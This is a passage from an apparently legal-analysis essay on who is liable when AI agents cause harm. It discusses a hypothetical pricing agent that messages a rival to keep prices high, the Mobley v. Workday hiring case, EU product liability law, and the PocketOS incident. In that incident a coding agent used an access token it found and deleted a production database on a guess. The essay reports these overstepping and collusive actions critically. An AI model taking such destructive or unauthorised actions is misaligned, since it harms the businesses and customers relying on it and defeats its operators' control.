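A vendor developed the pricing agent that proposed keeping parasols at full price, and a family shop deployed it. The shop's owner was the user, because she typed in her aims for the season.

On the tool view, the first person to consider is whoever gave the instruction. If the owner told the agent to stop the rival from discounting, she is the obvious person to blame. If she asked only for a profitable summer, supporters of this view have to look for somebody who was careless. That could be the vendor, which built an agent that could message competitors. If an employee had typed the instruction as part of her job, her employer would usually answer for her under ordinary vicarious liability.

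On the organisational view, the agent's offer to the rival was the shop's own offer, because the shop had put the agent in charge of its prices. This is convenient for customers, who know which shop sold them their parasols but have probably never heard of the vendor. It is harder on the shop, which uses a standard product and can see little of how it works.

Under the employee model, Diamantis's beneficial-control test assigns responsibility to whoever has substantial control over the agent and benefits substantially from it. That may be the vendor, the shop or both. The comparison with employees also lets customers argue that the shop was careless in choosing or supervising the agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that under American law, people who delegate work can be liable for this kind of carelessness. A shop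 that installed an agent with a reputation for collusion, or never looked at its messages, could therefore be at fault even if it had too little control to count as the agent's employer.

If the agent made the decision itself, someone else still has to answer for it financially, because the agent has no money. Under List's licensing proposal, either the vendor or the shop could accept that role. The theory doesn't determine which one should, so a regulator, a statute or an insurance contract would have to settle that.

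A court that attributes the offer to the shop can also find that the vendor built the agent badly, and it then has to decide how to divide responsibility between the shop and the vendor.

### Control, foresight, information, benefit and money

The same considerations come up whichever theory a court starts from. The pattern is usually similar, though the details vary by product.

| | Developer | Deployer | User |
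|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Training, built-in limits and updates | Permissions, connected systems and human checks | The wording of the task, and sometimes approval of each step |
| Foreseeability | Weaknesses that appear across many customers | Harm that is likely in this line of business | What could go wrong with this task |
| Access to information | Training data and test results | Logs and complaints | What she asked for and what she saw |
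| Benefit | Fees, and sometimes data | Lower costs or higher sales | Finished work |
| Ability to pay | Often high, but not for a small firm | Varies widely | Usually low |

It is harder to tell who controls an AI agent than who controls a human one. Krook (2026) observes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that ordinary agency involves two parties, whereas an AI agent has "a third person in the room", the developer, whose standing instructions operate alongside the user's. A user who asks the agent to book a holiday does not see those instructions and usually cannot change them.

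One way to weigh control and foresight together is to place liability on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Gabison and Xian think this favours making the agent's provider liable, since users may be unable to recognise or repair a defect. Providers reply that they cannot anticipate how customers will use an agent, so they cannot estimate their risk. Each side is right about some accidents. If the pricing agent messages rivals on behalf of every retailer that installs it, the vendor can correct the problem for all of them at once. If one shop connects it to the company bank account without a spending limit, the shop could easily have prevented the loss by setting one.

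Gabison and Xian would let providers and users divide such risks by contract, once courts and legislators have settled who is liable when there is no contract. That is reasonable for a national chain with its own lawyers, but the family shop cannot negotiate, and the people who buy parasols are not parties to the contract.

Krook divides criminal responsibility partly by what each party could be expected to know. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would commit an offence of intent if they knowingly got around an agent's safeguards. Developers would answer for harm to the public and for systemic risks. The common knowledge standard is difficult to apply because common knowledge about agents changes within months, and a shop owner may learn of a danger much later than a software engineer.

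Benefit and ability to pay are weaker grounds for blame, because neither earning $50 a month from the shop nor being rich shows that a developer was careless. But both matter for compensation. A company that profits from many customers can spread the cost of a rare accident among them through its prices, and a victim gains little from a court order against a company with no money or insurance.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

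In the leading American case about a developer's responsibility for its customers' decisions, Derek Mobley sued the hiring-software company Workday, not the employers that used its software, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Mobley is an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and that another job matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

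Workday argued that it only sold software and that the discrimination statutes did not apply to it. But those statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a company is an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this. At that stage of a case a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so Lin made no finding about what the software had done.

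One of Lin's two main reasons for treating software like a human decision-maker was that neither the statutes nor the earlier cases distinguish between the two. In a 1982 case, an outside company ran an employer's pension scheme using mortality tables that led to lower payments for women. In holding the company liable as an agent, the judges considered which job the employer had handed over, not how the company did it. Lin reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculations.

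Lin's other reason was that somebody has to be liable. At the hearing she had asked about a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, but whose customers do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that if the vendor were not an agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Companies could then escape responsibility for hiring decisions by handing them to someone else, "or here, artificial intelligence".

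The order does not cover all software that employers use. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly went beyond applying employers' criteria by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A vendor could therefore reduce its risk by selling tools that only apply each employer's written criteria. That might be good, because the employer would then have to choose and defend the criteria.

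Judge Lin attributed the screening to Workday because of the job it had allegedly taken on, so she did not need a theory of whether software weighs reasons. Her approach resembles the organisational view, except that the organisation is the developer. Employers can still be liable under her ruling, since she repeated the rule that they cannot avoid liability by delegating.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but under the case law, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Lin allowed him to seek to reinstate the claims if he found evidence of intent. His remaining federal claims are for disparate impact, which means that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent.

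In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over forty join the age claim against Workday. In June 2026, ruling on claims under California employment law, she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. She reasoned that California makes an agent "directly liable" for what it does itself on an employer's behalf, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July she refused to let Workday take an early appeal on whether federal age law protects job applicants from disparate impact, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have held that it does not.

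More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each employer chooses which features to switch on and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

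Lin took a different view in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged people over forty, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. The two approaches would suit different questions. A biased ranking can be the same for every employer that uses it, but whether it kept an applicant from getting a job depends on whether a recruiter like Priya followed it.

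Workday also points out that the applicants describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so this similarity gives Workday only limited support. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants reached an interview at each group of employers. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, so their expert could not make that comparison. An applicant can see only her own rejections, and Workday and its customers hold the records that could explain them.

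### Defective products in the European Union

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), developers can be liable for harm regardless of who made the decision. The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems and software that customers use over the internet among the products covered. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

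Suppose a heating controller that learns a family's routine runs the boiler so hot that the tap water scalds a child. Her parents must prove that the controller was defective, meaning less safe than people have a right to expect, and that the defect caused the burn. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the controller chose the temperature.

The manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the controller learned this behaviour after it left the factory. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The directive therefore closes part of the gap that Matthias described. It does not cover missed meetings, however, so the executive delayed by the lift would still receive no compensation.

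If the controller runs on another company's model and the model is defective, the parents can claim from both the model's developer and the controller's maker. Once they have a plausible case, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the parents show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer normally has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of new kinds of AI will probably rely on that defence often.

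Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property or data that they use only for work, or for a refused loan. The directive also covers only some defendants. A hospital that merely uses faulty software is not its manufacturer, although a company that substantially modifies a product can become one.

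The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault, including claims against deployers and claims for harm that product liability doesn't cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025), claims outside the product rules still depend on contract or other forms of liability. Much of that law differs between member states.

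Suppose the online lender operates in Europe and skipped a required check of its training data. A refused applicant who can prove this must still show that it caused the refusal, and the lender can reply that a properly checked model would have refused her too. The withdrawn directive's presumption was meant to help with this kind of problem. She can still demand an explanation of the refusal under the GDPR, but that may tell her how the model treated her income without revealing how the lender tested the model.

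### Who controlled what at PocketOS

The deletion of PocketOS's database shows how control can be spread among companies that each had a chance to prevent the harm. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the deletion about 30 hours afterwards in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, replied through a staff member, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

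According to Crane, the data loss happened on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found an access token that PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. Both accounts agree that Railway's system carried out the agent's command at once. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at car rental firms to collect vehicles, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered all the data, though Crane did not know this when he wrote.

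Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had unlimited power and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones for a single project, but concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both could be partly right, because a token for one project might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's live database. Abdelwahab doesn't describe a token that could only change domains.

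Anthropic, which developed the model, controlled its training and therefore how readily the model acted on a guess when it could have asked. Anthropic did not control which files PocketOS kept where the agent could read them. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, but developers can test for a tendency to take drastic steps on a guess.

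Cursor, the agent provider, controlled the instructions and tools it gave the model and when the product asked for a person's approval. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy live systems. He also reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in a feature meant to restrict what agents could do. If that is right, Cursor had some warning that its restrictions could fail.

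PocketOS was both deployer and user. It chose the agent, gave it the task, wrote the project's safety rules and left a powerful token in a file the agent could open. It also had no recent backup outside Railway. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticizes Crane for storing the token with his code. PocketOS could have fixed both the token storage and the backups without understanding anything about language models.

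Railway was not the developer, deployer or user of the agent, but it controlled the last step, the deletion itself. It waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted through its website, but did not wait when a program sent the same command. Railway extended the delay to programs within days of the incident, which suggests it could have done so earlier with little effort. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes Railway's reply as an admission of some fault. Crane put more weight on the systems around the model than on the model's behaviour, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*.

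The theories about who decided are not much help to PocketOS. If the deletion was the deployer's own act, PocketOS deleted its own database. That conclusion helps a rental firm that wants to sue PocketOS, but it gives PocketOS no claim against anyone else. To recover anything from its suppliers, PocketOS would have to show that they broke a contract or were careless. The European directive would not help PocketOS even if it were a European company, because it is not a natural person and used the data for business.

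### Dividing a loss of $100,000

Suppose PocketOS lost $100,000 in staff time and refunds, and a court assigned 20% of the fault to the model developer, 30% to the agent provider, 40% to PocketOS as the customer and 10% to the cloud host. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate what any real company deserves. The example also ignores that many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and that suppliers' contracts often cap what they have to pay.

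PocketOS must bear its own 40%, so it can recover at most $60,000. The amount it collects may depend on whether the other companies are liable severally or jointly. If liability is several, each company pays only its own share. If it is joint, PocketOS can collect the whole $60,000 from any one of them, and that company must then try to recover the others' shares.

If all the companies can pay, both rules give PocketOS $60,000. If the agent provider is bankrupt, PocketOS gets $20,000 from the developer and $10,000 from the host under several liability, and loses the other $30,000. Under joint liability it can still collect the full $60,000, for example from the developer. If the developer and the host then split the bankrupt company's share in proportion to their own fault, the developer ends up paying $40,000 and the host $20,000, each twice its original share.

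The result would be different if the $100,000 loss fell on an outsider, such as a rental firm that did nothing wrong. PocketOS would then be one of the four defendants, and as a small business it may be the one that cannot pay.

| Who claims | Who cannot pay | Recovered under several liability | Recovered under joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Nobody | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| PocketOS | Agent provider | $30,000 | $60,000 |
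| Rental firm | Nobody | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Rental firm | PocketOS | $60,000 | $100,000 |

When a company cannot pay, the two rules place the loss on different people. The argument for joint liability is strongest in the rental firm's case, because the firm had no part in choosing the agent, the model or the host. The argument against it is that a host with 10% of the fault might have to pay everything. Claimants would also have a reason to look for some small fault in the richest company, which in AI cases will often be the model developer. European lawmakers accepted that risk for defective products, since the directive makes manufacturers who are liable for the same damage jointly liable.

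Joint liability is harder to justify when the claimant was more at fault than any of the defendants, as PocketOS was in this example. Some American states compromise by dividing the missing amount among everyone at fault, including the claimant. With the agent provider bankrupt, the remaining shares are 20, 40 and 10, which total 70. PocketOS would bear 40/70 of the missing $30,000, or about $17,100, and recover about $42,900.

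The percentages of fault a court assigns can matter as much as the rule it applies. A court that asked who could have avoided the loss most cheaply might assign Railway 40% and PocketOS 10%, because Railway already had a 48-hour delay on its website and only had to extend it beyond the website. PocketOS could then recover up to $90,000. If the court instead gave more weight to the stored token and the old backup, it might assign PocketOS 55%, and in many states a claimant who is mostly at fault recovers nothing.

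The rental firm would have to sue companies it had never dealt with. It could get PocketOS's account of the weekend by asking, but it would probably need a court order to see Cursor's instructions to the model or Anthropic's tests. California's section 1714.46 bars the excuse that the agent acted on its own, but the firm would still have to prove what each company had done wrong.
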